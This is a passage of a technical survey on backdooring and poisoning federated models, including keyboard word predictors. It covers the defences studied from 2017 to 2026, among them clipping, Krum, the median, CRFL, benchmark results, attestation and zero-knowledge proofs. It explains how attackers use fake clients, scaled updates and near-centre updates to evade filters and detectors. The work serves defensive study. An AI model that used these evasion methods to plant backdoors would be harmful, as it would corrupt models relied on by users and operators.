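On phones, much of the protection comes from random selection. Suppose a system has 1,000,000 clients, of which 100 are compromised, and the server draws 1,000 clients per round. Each compromised client then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking part. The chance that the server misses all 100 is about

0.999^100 ≈ 0.905

so about 9.5% of rounds contain at least one attacker. Nearly all of these contain exactly one, and only about 0.5% of all rounds contain two or more. The chance of drawing 50 attackers in the same round is less than 1 in 10^120, which is impossible for practical purposes.

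The Cornell group's attack on a clipped word predictor worked when at least 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round were malicious. To average 50 per round here, the attacker would need 50,000 compromised clients instead of 100. But if the server doesn't clip updates, model replacement needs only one malicious client in a round. At least one of the 100 compromised clients would take part in about 286 of the 3,000 rounds. The chance that at least one takes part in the last 50 rounds is over 99%, and a backdoor planted then would have to survive little honest training.

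Random selection therefore makes it very hard to get many malicious clients into one round, but does little to keep out a single one. Clipping matters because it forces the attacker to use many clients in one round or to participate in repeated rounds.

The number of clients per round also affects how well a simulation applies to a real system. Wang and colleagues planted backdoors despite clipping, with one attacker every ten rounds, roughly the frequency in the example above. But the server in their image experiments averaged only 10 clients per round, so the attacker supplied a tenth of the updates in its round, compared with a thousandth in the example. If updates are weighted equally and the clipping bound is the same, the attacker in the example can move the global model only a hundredth as far each time.

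Without clipping, selecting more clients per round helps the attacker, because each round is more likely to include a compromised client. If 0.01% of clients were compromised, an attacker would appear in only one of every 200 to 400 rounds in the simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues. The Japanese Gboard model trained with 6,500 phones per round, so the same share would put at least one attacker in about 48% of rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that model poisoning against plain averaging became stronger as the server selected more clients.

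Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use similar arithmetic in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* to criticise attacks that assume a fixed number of malicious clients in every round. They calculate that if a server selects 10 of 100 clients, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four in a given round. The exact number is 69 if the server never picks the same client twice in a round, but this hardly weakens their criticism.

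Their other example understates the attacker's chances. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.1^5, or 0.001%, when each client has a 10% chance of selection. That is the chance that one particular client is selected in five particular rounds. If 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, each round has a 67% chance of including at least one of them, and five rounds in a row have a 13% chance. An attacker rarely needs consecutive rounds, and random selection only slightly weakened the backdoor that Sun and colleagues tested. The inflated share of malicious clients in many experiments probably distorts the results more than the regular schedule does.

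Chen and colleagues also ran existing attacks under what they consider practical conditions, in which both data and devices varied. Unlike the 2021 experiments, theirs covered backdoors as well as untargeted poisoning, and used image, text and tabular data. They report that the attacks became much less stable and more dependent on the dataset, and that several either stopped working well or clearly reduced performance on the main task. They argue against judging an attack only by its success in the final round, since a backdoor that comes and goes may be absent from the version a company releases. These results are the most direct evidence that research overstates the risk of backdoors on phones, although they don't show that the risk is small for every task.

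### The price of a fake client

The low percentages are based on the assumption that every malicious client is a real user's device that an attacker has compromised. Fake clients are much cheaper. Mozaffari and colleagues note that an attacker can run many simulated Android phones on one computer and fully control each one. The attacker doesn't need to get past anyone's antivirus software.

Fake clients can cost an attacker less than compromised ones. In one example, which uses internet-connected devices such as traffic cameras, the assumed price for control of an infected device is $1, but only one device in 100 runs the program that takes part in training. The attacker must therefore buy 10,000 devices for $10,000 to get 100 compromised clients with real data. For 100 fake clients, it can buy any 100 devices for $100 and install the program on them.

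A mixed attack uses both compromised and fake clients. The attacker trains a generative model on the pictures from a few compromised clients, and the model produces new pictures for the fake clients. The fake clients use these to estimate what honest updates look like, and the attacker designs harmful updates similar enough to get past the server's defence.

Mozaffari and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10 with 1,000 original clients, 25 of them selected per round. The table shows the global model's best accuracy when malicious clients made up 10% of the total and the server clipped updates at a length of 0.5:

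| Attacker | Compromised clients | Fake clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $0 | 78.9% |
| Fake clients only | 0 | 112 | $112 | 52.5% |
| Mixed | 1 | 110 | $111 | 49.5% |
| Mixed | 5 | 106 | $500 | 44.8% |
| Compromised clients only | 100 | 0 | $10,000 | 41.7% |

An attacker could do most of the damage for about $100. Clipping failed here partly because honest updates shrink as the model converges, while malicious updates can stay at the maximum length that clipping allows. After about 1,500 of the 2,000 rounds, each fake client moved the model further than an honest one did.

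A little real data made more difference when the server used a filter that keeps only updates lying close together. Fake clients without any real data lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Adding one compromised client increased the drop to 35.2 points, even though that client held only one airplane picture and none from three of the ten classes. With five compromised clients, the drop was 47.8 points. It was only 6.5 points when the attacker gave the fake clients copies of those five clients' pictures instead of generated ones, because the copies produced updates too similar to guide the attack. The researchers add that suitable public data could replace the compromised clients.

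These results don't contradict the finding that clipping is enough within the practical ranges, because malicious clients made up 10% of the total in one paper and 0.01% in the other. Houmansadr co-wrote both. Whether clipping is enough for a deployed system therefore depends on whether an attacker can flood it with clients.

Mozaffari and colleagues accept that Gboard and Siri have adequate protection against fake clients. They see the danger in systems built on less secure third-party software, and in training on social network users, because fake accounts are common there. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before adopting federated learning. This advice is sensible, but it means their reassuring results apply only to companies that have followed it.

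The sampling example shows how much this changes. To supply 50 of every 1,000 selected clients in a system with a million genuine ones, an attacker would need about 52,600 fake clients:

0.05 × 1,000,000 / 0.95 ≈ 52,600

At $1 each, they would cost about $53,000. At $100 each, the 50,000 compromised clients needed for the same share would cost $5 million. Both prices are assumptions, not market prices, so the ratio is more useful than the totals, though it too would change if more of the infected devices ran the target program.

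Mozaffari and colleagues measured only lost accuracy, so their results are not direct evidence about backdoors. A backdoor attacker would still benefit from cheap clients, because controlling a larger share of the updates helps the attacker get past clipping.

### Worst-case and realistic attackers

Fenaux and colleagues assume a well-informed attacker instead of estimating what resources a real one would have. Their attacker knows the aggregation rule and all its settings, and sees every honest update before sending its own. It can therefore run the server's calculation itself and adjust its updates until the server accepts them. It controls at most eight of the 20 clients, and it has to preserve accuracy on the main task because nobody would deploy a visibly broken model. The researchers compare this to cryptography, where designers assume a very powerful opponent. A defence that withstands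 an attacker this well-informed should also withstand one that knows less.

The logic is sound, but tests can only partly support it. Researchers can try only the attacks they have thought of, so an attacker with the same information and a better idea might still succeed. *Hammer and Anvil* reports that some combined defences were never beaten in its tests, which is good evidence but not proof.

Chen and colleagues object that an attacker who waited for the other clients' updates would finish after the slowest of them and might miss the server's deadline. An insider at the company that runs the server is best placed to read all the updates, but may also be able to change the global model directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues similarly argue that insiders who could compromise more than 10% of an app's users could probably take over the server too.

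An attack that works only with full information doesn't show that a real system is in danger, but a defence that survives such an attack is reassuring because it doesn't depend on guesses about the attacker's resources. An attack that succeeds under realistic conditions, with few clients and little knowledge, should worry engineers. A defence that succeeds under those conditions may still fail as soon as an assumption changes, for instance when someone finds a flaw in a widely used app and gains control of a million phones in a day.

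Planning for the worst case also means sacrificing some accuracy. Mozaffari and colleagues found that a clipping bound of 0.5 gave 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR10 without an attack, compared with 83.7% for a bound of 2. With 10% of clients compromised, the tighter bound limited the loss to 37 points, while accuracy under the looser bound fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. A company that expects almost no attackers would give up nearly five points of accuracy for protection it may never need.

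Later papers can also loosen assumptions that were meant to be realistic. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) presents an attack in which a malicious client leaves its data unaltered but repeatedly trains on the examples that are hardest for the model. The paper adopts Shejwalkar and colleagues' table of practical settings but raises the limit on malicious clients for data poisoning from 0.1% to 10%. The attack also replaces the part of the training software that chooses examples. An attacker who can do that has the access needed for model poisoning, for which the original limit was 0.01%, a thousandth of what *BadSampler* allows.

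The realistic threat model seems the better guide for a large phone system that checks its devices and clips updates. A small consortium is closer to the worst case, because a member that takes part in every round can work out the other members' combined update from the previous round. That is much less than Fenaux and colleagues assume an attacker knows, but far more than one phone in a billion could learn.

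### Evidence from live systems

Both sides rely on simulations and estimates. Neither the percentages that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose nor the prices that Mozaffari and colleagues assume come from a recorded poisoning of a deployed federated system. The 2021 paper cites real incidents of other kinds, such as the 5.4 billion fake accounts that Facebook shut down between January and November 2019 and the huge collections of stolen passwords that thieves have published. These incidents show that people can create accounts and steal data on an enormous scale, but not that anyone has used such means to poison a shared model.

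A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that backdoors are rare. A person who sees an odd suggestion on a keyboard has little reason to suspect an attack, and a server that discards individual updates can't trace an attack later. Even untargeted poisoning might go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%.

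The evidence about what defenders have done is better. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 federated learning platforms, nine of them from industry. All nine offer plain federated averaging, but only IBM's and Alibaba's list an aggregation rule designed to resist malicious clients. They attribute the low uptake of such defences to their complexity and the extra computing and infrastructure they need. Seven of the nine list differential privacy, which usually includes clipping, so the least demanding protection is often available. Feature lists don't show which users have switched it on.

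## Filtering updates at the server (2017 to 2026)

Norm clipping limits only the length of each update and keeps every update in the average. A server that can read individual updates can also leave some of them out, or replace the average with a rule whose result a few extreme values can't shift.

The best-known rules of this kind are older than the 2018 backdoor attack. They were meant to keep a model converging when faulty or hostile machines send wrong gradients. Computer scientists call a participant that may send anything "Byzantine", and much of this research uses that word for what this report calls a malicious client.

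### Krum

Blanchard et al. (2017) proposed Krum in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* and argued that it was the first provably Byzantine-resilient method for distributed gradient descent. Krum assumes that honest updates resemble one another, so the server keeps only the update that is closest to its nearest neighbours.

The server first decides how many malicious clients, f, it wants to tolerate among the n that report. It measures the distance between every pair of updates. For each update it then takes the n − f − 2 closest others and adds up the squared distances:

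score of update i = Σ ‖u_i − u_j‖², summed over its n − f − 2 closest neighbours

The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The rule requires at least 2f + 3 clients to tolerate f malicious ones, so tolerating one malicious client requires at least five clients in total.

Suppose four honest clients and one attacker train the one-weight model, and the attacker sends the scaled update of 50 from the model replacement example. With n = 5 and f = 1, each score counts two neighbours:

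| Client | Update | Two closest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.04 and 0.06 | 0.0034 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.06 and 0.01 | 0.0013 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.04 and 0.01 | 0.0029 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.06 and 0.04 | 0.0100 |
| Attacker | 50 | 0.12 and 0.06 | about 4,982 |

The server selects B's update of 0.04. A plain average of the five would have been about 10.

The server must count only the closest neighbours. If it added up the distances to all other updates, the update nearest the overall average would get the lowest score. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), the preprint of the same work, points out that two malicious clients could exploit this. For example, one sends 50, which drags the average to about 10, and the other sends 10 and gets the lowest score.

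The preprint also explains why the spread of the honest updates limits how far Krum's selected update can be from the true gradient, even when an attacker sent it. If a malicious update has the lowest score, its score is no higher than that of any honest update. An honest update's score counts its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and leaves out the other f + 1 updates. At most f of those are malicious, so at least one is honest, and it lies at least as far away as every neighbour counted. The distances between honest updates therefore limit the honest update's score, and with it the malicious update's score.

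That limit is useful only if the honest updates lie close together. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) sets out the exact condition from Krum's proof. For n = 10 and f = 1, it works out as

23 × variance of the honest gradients < (length of the true gradient)²

The ten honest updates in the earlier toy round averaged 0.04 and had a variance of about 0.0029. This makes the left side 0.067 and the right side 0.0016, so the condition fails by a factor of about 40. The condition also gets harder to meet during training, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the differences between clients remain.

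Krum doesn't work with secure aggregation, since the server has to compare individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also point out that Krum makes a single client's model the next global model, so part of that client's data might be recoverable from it.

### The median and the trimmed mean

Other rules treat each weight separately. With the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle of the clients' values for each weight. With the trimmed mean, it discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. For the five updates in the table, the median is 0.06, and the trimmed mean is 0.073 if the server drops one value at each end. Both results would stay the same if the attacker sent 5,000 instead of 50.

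Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate these rules can be. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error of the trimmed mean is

α/√k + 1/√(km)

where α is the share of malicious clients, k is the number of examples each client holds, and m is the number of clients. The median has an extra term of 1/k but needs weaker assumptions. Only the second term shrinks as more clients join. If 10% of clients are malicious and each client holds 100 examples, the first term stays at 0.01 whether there are a thousand clients or a billion. The analysis assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

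When clients have different kinds of data, taking the median of their updates can discard what federated learning is supposed to collect. Suppose five clients train a word predictor, and only two of them use a certain rare word. Their updates to one of the word's weights are 0.2 and 0.3. The other three clients leave that weight unchanged, so their updates are 0. The average is 0.1, so the model learns something about the word. The median is 0, as it will be in every round in which most clients haven't used the word.

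This probably explains much of the drop in accuracy when Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word predictor with median-based aggregation instead of averaging. With no attack, accuracy was 16.2%, compared with 19.3% for averaging. They describe the general problem as limiting the influence of updates that go against the majority. The median did protect against model replacement, because an attacker who changes the rows for rare trigger words is outvoted too, but it doesn't distinguish an attacker's rare phrases from an honest user's.

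The median and the trimmed mean don't work with existing secure aggregation either, because they can't be computed from a sum. Engineers would have to design a new protocol to support them.

### Backdoored updates near the centre

To stop convergence, an attacker has to push the model far from where the honest clients would take it, which produces updates that Krum and the median can exclude. A backdoor attacker wants the model to converge and work well, and may need to change it only slightly. Krum's guarantee allows the server to select a malicious update if it is close to the honest ones. Such an update does little harm to convergence but can be enough to plant a backdoor.

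Krum can even favour the attacker. Late in training, honest updates have little in common, so in a network with millions of weights they are nearly at right angles to one another. Suppose they are exactly at right angles and each has a length of 1. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between any two is 1 + 1 = 2. A malicious update with a length of 0.3, at right angles to the others, has a squared distance of 1 + 0.09 = 1.09 from each of them. It is closer to every honest update than they are to one another, so it gets the lowest score.

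An honest client that barely changed its model would have the same advantage, so in these conditions Krum tends to select the client whose model changed least.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested Krum in 2018 with 1,000 clients in a single round. Honest updates were widely scattered, so an attacker with a tiny fraction of the clients could submit a backdoored model close to the current global model, and Krum would be very likely to select it. Because Krum selects one model instead of averaging, the attacker didn't need to scale the update, and the backdoored model became the global model. This made the attack easier than against a plain average.

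They also trained backdoored models with an added penalty for looking unusual. These models got past several plausible detectors, including one that compared the direction of each submitted model with that of the global model.

### The cost in accuracy

A company pays for an aggregation rule in every round, whether or not anyone attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the accuracy of many rules on CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients, heterogeneous data and no attacker:

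| Aggregation rule | Accuracy | Does the server need to see individual updates? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 86.6% | No |
| Norm clipping | 86.6% | No, if clients can prove the length of their updates |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | Yes |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | Yes |
| Median | 84.2% | Yes |
| Krum | 46.9% | Yes |
| Majority vote on whether each weight goes up or down | 35.1% | No, if clients can prove they cast one vote per weight |

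Krum does so badly because it keeps only one client's update per round and loses the benefit of averaging. Multi-Krum restores most of that benefit. The server selects an update with Krum, sets it aside, and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has enough to average.

Engineers preferred Multi-Krum for years without any proof that it was robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They bound how far malicious clients can pull Multi-Krum's result from the honest average, and show that the bounds are never worse than Krum's and are better in realistic conditions. The bounds limit error in the average, so they do not address backdoored updates that lie close to the honest average.

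Comparing every pair of complete updates also takes time. A round with 1,000 clients requires about 500,000 comparisons, and a round with 6,500 phones, the number used per round to train Google's Japanese model, would require about 21 million.

These drops in accuracy vary a lot between experiments. The median lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points from 86.6% on CIFAR10, but by 3.1 points from 19.3% on the Cornell word predictor, about a sixth of the model's accuracy. In an image test in *BackFed*, models trained from scratch without an attack reached 74.8% with averaging, 68.2% with Krum and 54.1% with the median, which reversed the ranking of Krum and the median. An engineer would have to measure the drop on the actual task.

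### A certified defence

Krum and the median come with theorems about convergence or estimating an average. *CRFL* (certifiably robust federated learning), by Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), proves a theorem about backdoors. Its guarantee applies to one prediction at a time. If certain conditions hold, the model would have given the same answer for that input had the attackers trained honestly.

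In each round, the server averages the updates as usual. It then clips the global model, scaling down all the weights if their norm exceeds a bound, and adds random noise to every weight before sending the model out. After the last round, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the finished model. Each copy classifies the input, and their majority vote is the prediction.

The noise makes the guarantee possible. If a backdoor has moved the weights only slightly, noisy copies of the backdoored model are statistically hard to distinguish from noisy copies of the model honest training would have produced. A prediction with a clear majority in one set of copies must therefore also have the majority in the other. Honest rounds after the attack, each with its own clipping and noise, can only make the two sets more alike.

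The theorem turns this into a radius, which is the largest change to the attacker's training examples that the guarantee covers. For R identical attackers, and leaving out the effect of later rounds, which was negligible at the settings used in the tests, the radius is

σ × √(−ln(1 − (√a − √b)²)) / (√2 × R × L × p × γ × s × λ × q)

Here σ is the amount of noise, a is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes, and b is an upper bound on the runner-up's. L measures how sharply the gradient can change when the data change. Each attacker has a weight in the average (p), a scaling factor (γ), a number of local training steps (s), a learning rate (λ) and a share of poisoned examples in each batch (q).

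For handwritten digits, with one attacker among 20 equally weighted clients, the paper uses γ = 10, s = 30, λ = 0.001, q = 0.05 and σ = 0.01, which makes L about 4.1. If 70% of the copies vote for the winning class and 10% for the runner-up, the radius is about 1.3. Turning one black pixel completely white is a change of length 1, so the guarantee covers a trigger of roughly that size.

The attacker chooses γ, s, λ and q, and the server can't observe any of them, so the guarantee holds only under assumed limits on their values. An attacker who scales by 1,000 instead of 10 shrinks the radius to 0.013. Clipping each update would limit the effect of scaling, but the theorem doesn't include clipping.

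The proof also assumes that all attackers act together in a single round and that the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has one valley for training to descend into. Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity assumption, and Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, a single-layer model. The value of L in their experiments covers changes to the picture but not to its label, so it leaves out the green-car backdoor, in which the attacker relabels an ordinary photograph. They suggest that the framework could treat edge-case backdoors as a change to the whole example, but they didn't test this.

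More noise increases the radius and lowers accuracy. In the CIFAR10 comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, CRFL reached 64.1% accuracy without an attack, more than 22 points below plain averaging. CRFL's practical advantage over Krum and the median is that it should be compatible with secure aggregation, because the server works only on the combined model.

### How filters did in a common benchmark

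*BackFed* tests these rules under the same conditions. The server saw every update but had no clean data. Malicious clients made up 10% of the total and didn't know which rule the server used.

Some attacks had looked stronger than they were because of mistakes in the original code. A3FL's code let the attacker use pixel values that no real image can contain, and the attack succeeded considerably less often after *BackFed* corrected this. Neurotoxin had trained and tested its backdoor on the same data. A third attack, which splits a trigger among several clients, did worse than an ordinary trigger unless the server selected those clients together.

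The defences had their own problems. The table shows backdoor accuracy at the end of the benchmark's 300-round attack, in which malicious clients trained on poisoned data without scaling their updates:

| Rule | Pixel trigger, CIFAR-10 | Edge cases, CIFAR-10 | Pixel trigger, handwriting | Edge cases, handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 58.2% | 46.6% | 65.2% | 91.6% |
| Median | 59.5% | 50.7% | 26.4% | 88.5% |
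| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 85.6% | 93.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 0.2% | 96.5% |

The trimmed mean made all these backdoors stronger, probably because poisoned updates of ordinary size fall within the range the server keeps, while some honest values that would have corrected them fall outside it. Krum stopped the pixel trigger almost completely but failed against edge cases in handwriting. None of the four rules stopped IBA, the benchmark's strongest attack.

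When the malicious clients instead sent scaled updates in a single round, the trimmed mean cut backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 0.8%. Krum only cut it to 75.8%, because the scaled updates were close to each other, though far from the honest ones.

*BackFed* also tested detectors, which try to remove malicious updates before the server averages the rest. FLAME groups updates by direction and removes the outliers. On CIFAR-10, it removed 11.5% of the malicious updates that carried the pixel trigger, and only 4.1% of the updates it removed were malicious. Random removal would have had a higher share, because these figures cover only rounds in which at least one of the ten selected clients was malicious. Backdoor accuracy was 84.2% with FLAME and 58.2% with no defence. Another detector, BackdoorIndicator, flagged 99.1% of honest updates in rounds without an attacker.

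Multi-Krum was the best detector on CIFAR-10. It caught about 83% of malicious updates and reduced the pixel backdoor's success rate to 12.2%, though the edge-case backdoor still succeeded 35.4% of the time. But the researchers gave the server the exact number of malicious clients in each round, which no real server has. Even so, in the handwriting test Multi-Krum caught only 26% of the malicious updates carrying the pixel trigger and 2% of those with edge cases. The clients in that test varied because their data came from different people's handwriting, whereas the researchers created the variation in CIFAR-10 artificially.

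Backdoor accuracy was low in most of the tests with one rule, which reverses the direction of the update for any weight on which too few clients agree. But in the test without an attack, a model trained with this rule reached an accuracy of only 27.9%, compared with 74.8% for averaging.

All of these filters and detectors require sight of individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation.

### Filtering combined with clean data

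The benchmark's two results for the trimmed mean, 0.8% against scaled updates and 82.6% against ordinary-sized ones, fit a theory that Fenaux and colleagues proposed the same year. They sort backdoor attacks by δ (delta), the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one.

Filters and robust aggregation rules work when δ is large, because malicious updates then stand out or exceed a limit. Other defences work on the global model after aggregation, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on clean data that the server holds. Fine-tuning works when δ is small, because a little honest training removes a weakly planted backdoor. Removing a strong one would take so much retraining that the model would lose what it had learned from the clients.

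Each type of defence therefore misses some backdoors. Suppose a filter removes every backdoor with δ above 3, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with δ below 2. If the server uses only the filter, an attacker can evade it by keeping δ below 3. If the server uses only fine-tuning, the attacker can keep δ above 2. If the server uses both, only backdoors with δ between 2 and 3 survive. A filter that worked down to 2, or fine-tuning that worked up to 3, would close this gap. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences leaves no gap.

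The introduction to *Hammer and Anvil* claims to break 13 defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and some with only one. The paper presents attacks against all 13 but tests seven. In those tests, a single malicious client broke Krum, norm clipping, and fine-tuning used on its own. Breaking FLAME and two versions of a median-based rule took two clients each, and breaking Multi-Metrics, which scores updates by three measures of distance and keeps the best 30%, took four.

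Krum's effectiveness depends heavily on whether the attacker prepares for it. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy under Krum was 5.1% with *BackFed*'s pixel trigger, but 97.3% in these tests, where the attacker controls a single client, knows the rule and sees all the honest updates.

The six untested defences include four detectors from 2025. MARS looks for individual units in a client's network that appear to carry a backdoor. BART-FL compresses the updates, sorts them into two groups and keeps the group that appears honest. AlignIns checks whether an update's direction, and the signs of its largest entries, agree with the majority. MASA makes each submitted model unlearn the main task and measures how quickly its errors grow, which requires the server to have clean data. All four need individual updates and assume that malicious ones differ measurably from an honest majority. Fenaux and colleagues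 make the plausible but untested prediction that their attacks will work on these detectors, because the detectors rely on the same principles as Krum and Multi-Metrics.

For the combined defence, the server applies one of the filters or rules in every round, then fine-tunes the model on 2,000 clean pictures. It varies the learning rate, raising it at times to shake the backdoor loose, and clips the gradients so that the high rate doesn't destroy the model. These are the results on CIFAR-10, where an attack counts as successful if backdoor accuracy exceeds 50%:

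| Filter or rule | Malicious clients needed, alone | Malicious clients needed, with fine-tuning | Backdoor accuracy with fine-tuning | Main-task accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
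| The same, repeated and averaged | 2 | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

Three combinations withstood the attack with eight malicious clients out of 20, the most that the researchers tried. They also withstood it when the clients' data were heterogeneous, and on a second dataset of handwritten digits. They did much better than any single filter, even though the attacker had far more information than a real one is likely to have.

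"Held" is used loosely here. With Multi-Metrics, more than a third of the attacker's chosen inputs still produced the attacker's label. Older attacks that weren't designed for these defences mostly succeeded on only 3 to 4% of such inputs, so a real backdoor remained. Main-task accuracy was also five to ten points below the 84.6% of an undefended model facing the same number of attackers.

The theory doesn't predict which pairs will work. Three of the six combinations failed although each joined the two recommended types, and the researchers could identify the good ones only by testing. Their argument that no stronger attack exists also assumes that only δ matters. They reason that an attack optimal against the filter must also be optimal against the combination, because it already has the largest δ the filter allows. But two backdoors with the same δ may differ in how easily fine-tuning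 removes them. A few thousand ordinary pictures will contain hardly any edge cases, so fine-tuning on them may leave an edge-case backdoor in place for the same reason that honest clients do. The researchers don't include an edge-case backdoor in their list of attacks.

The clean data are also an obstacle because they have to come from the same distribution as the clients' data. Fenaux and colleagues suggest getting them from a trusted client, public data or volunteers. In their tests the server held 4% of the training data, slightly less than one client held. A group of hospitals could probably nominate one member to supply that much. Finding suitable data for a phone keyboard is harder, because public text differs from what people type. *BackFed* excludes defences of this kind on the grounds that keeping clean data on the server is contrary to the purpose of federated learning.

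Fine-tuning needs only the combined model, so it works with secure aggregation, unlike FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics. A system that keeps updates hidden could still combine fine-tuning with norm clipping by using cryptographic proofs of each update's length. However, four malicious clients out of 20 defeated that combination. Attackers can reach that share far more easily among 20 hospitals than among millions of phones.

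## Verifying or relocating the client's training (2019 to 2026)

Filters and limits on update length don't fix the underlying problem, which is that the server receives numbers from a computation it cannot observe. Engineers have tried to fix this in four ways: checking the device, making the client prove something about its hidden update, recording the training as it runs, and moving the training off the client altogether.

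| Approach | What someone can verify | What they must still trust | What a malicious client can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device attestation | The phone and the app are genuine | The phone's hardware and operating system | Feed the app misleading data, or exploit a bug in it |
| Proofs about updates | The hidden update is within a bound | The cryptography | Send any update within the bound |
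| Attested training | The client ran the prescribed steps | Isolated hardware on the client, and the code that records the run | Train on false data |
| Training in isolated server hardware | The server runs published code | The processor's maker | Upload false data |

### Checking the device

Remote attestation is a signed statement from a device's hardware or operating system about the software it is running. Phones take part in Google's federated learning system anonymously, so the server can't use people's identities to exclude malicious clients. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore used Android's attestation, which lets the server reject devices that are not genuine without learning who owns the genuine ones.

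If the check works, an attacker can't enrol thousands of simulated phones from one computer. The attacker needs real phones running the real app, which cost far more.

But a genuine phone can still supply misleading data. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of content farms using uncompromised phones to steer a model, and leave this threat outside the scope of their design. An attacker could buy 1,000 ordinary phones and pay people to type the same advertising sentence on them all day. Every phone would pass the check because nobody has altered its software.

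This kind of attestation also identifies a program without monitoring what it does as it runs, so an attacker who finds a bug in the genuine app may be able to make it jump to other code. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore claim only "some protection" against compromised devices. The check should require little computation, since the phone only has to produce a short signed statement, but it excludes honest people whose phones fail it.

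### Proving that a hidden update is small

Norm clipping stops a single client from replacing the model, but a server can't clip an update that secure aggregation hides from it, and an attacker won't clip its own. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adding zero-knowledge proofs to secure aggregation. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

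Their protocol changes how clients mask their updates. In the earlier example, clients A, B and C held updates of 3, 5 and 4, and their masks came to 17, −8 and −9. Instead of adding the mask to the update, each client now uses both as exponents of two public values, g and h:

A sends g^3 × h^17

B sends g^5 × h^−8

C sends g^4 × h^−9

When the server multiplies the three messages, the exponents add up, the masks cancel, and g^12 remains. The protocol uses a kind of arithmetic in which recovering a large exponent from a result is infeasible, so the server can't unmask a single client. It can find the 12 because the sum of the updates is fairly small. Each client also sends g raised to its mask, which lets the server check that the masks add up correctly. If they don't, the server abandons the round and tries other clients.

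Each message is a commitment, which hides the update but prevents the client from changing it later. The client can therefore prove statements about the hidden numbers. To prove that a weight's change lies between 0 and 255, for example, the client writes it with eight binary digits and proves that each digit is 0 or 1. The client shifts the scale to handle negative numbers. Bulletproofs, an existing method, combines the proofs for all weights into one short proof.

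Proving that an update's length is within a limit takes an extra step, because the length depends on the sum of the squared entries and the arithmetic wraps around. If numbers wrapped at 97, an entry of 14 would have a square of 196, which would appear as 2, so an attacker could pass off a large entry as a small one. The client therefore first proves that every entry is small enough that the sum of squares cannot wrap, and then that this sum is below the limit.

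The server also has to choose the limit without seeing any updates. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that clients report the lengths of their updates and that the server set the limit at 1.5 times the median. Clients could lie, but as long as fewer than half do, the median stays within the range of the honest reports. In tests, this kept the limit between 0.24 and 0.86 for handwritten digits and between 1.96 and 2.81 for CIFAR-10 images, and it blocked backdoors on common inputs without slowing training. The method reveals each update's length, which the researchers consider a marginal loss of privacy.

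The proofs require a lot of computation and bandwidth. For an update of 262,000 weights, a client needed 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 on a slower one to prove that the update's length was within a limit. It then had to upload 75 MB, 72 times as much as the plain update. The server spent about 20 seconds checking each client. At that rate, checking 500 clients in a round would take one server almost three hours, though it could share the work among many machines.

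Checking only some weights saves most of the computation when the limit applies to each weight separately. The server waits until the clients have committed to their updates, then randomly picks which weights to check. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a working attack must push at least 0.5% of the weights over the limit. If the server checks s weights, the chance of missing all those over the limit is about 0.995^s, which is one in 100 million when s is about 3,700. Checking only some weights cut the client's time for 262,000 weights from 154 to 9 seconds.

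An attacker who changes a single weight would escape this check about 98.6% of the time. The researchers think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. But Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), discussing a similar scheme in *ACORN*, argue that large changes to one or a few entries can corrupt a model. Corrupting a model this way looks much easier than planting a precise backdoor, so the shortcut probably protects less well against untargeted attacks than against backdoors.

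*ACORN*, whose authors mostly worked at Google, reduces the amount of data each client uploads. A *RoFL* client sends a commitment for every weight, while an *ACORN* client makes one commitment of 256 bits to the whole update. *ACORN* also proves the range of each entry differently. To show that x lies between 0 and 15, the client shows that x × (15 − x) isn't negative. It does this by writing four times the product, plus one, as a sum of three squares. If x = 3, the product is 36, and

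4 × 36 + 1 = 145 = 12² + 1² + 0²

If x = 17, the product is −34 and the result is −135, which no sum of squares can equal. The client must also prove that none of these numbers has wrapped around, but this proof can be rough, so it takes little computation. *Armadillo* (2025) adds similar proofs, based on four squares, to another secure aggregation protocol.

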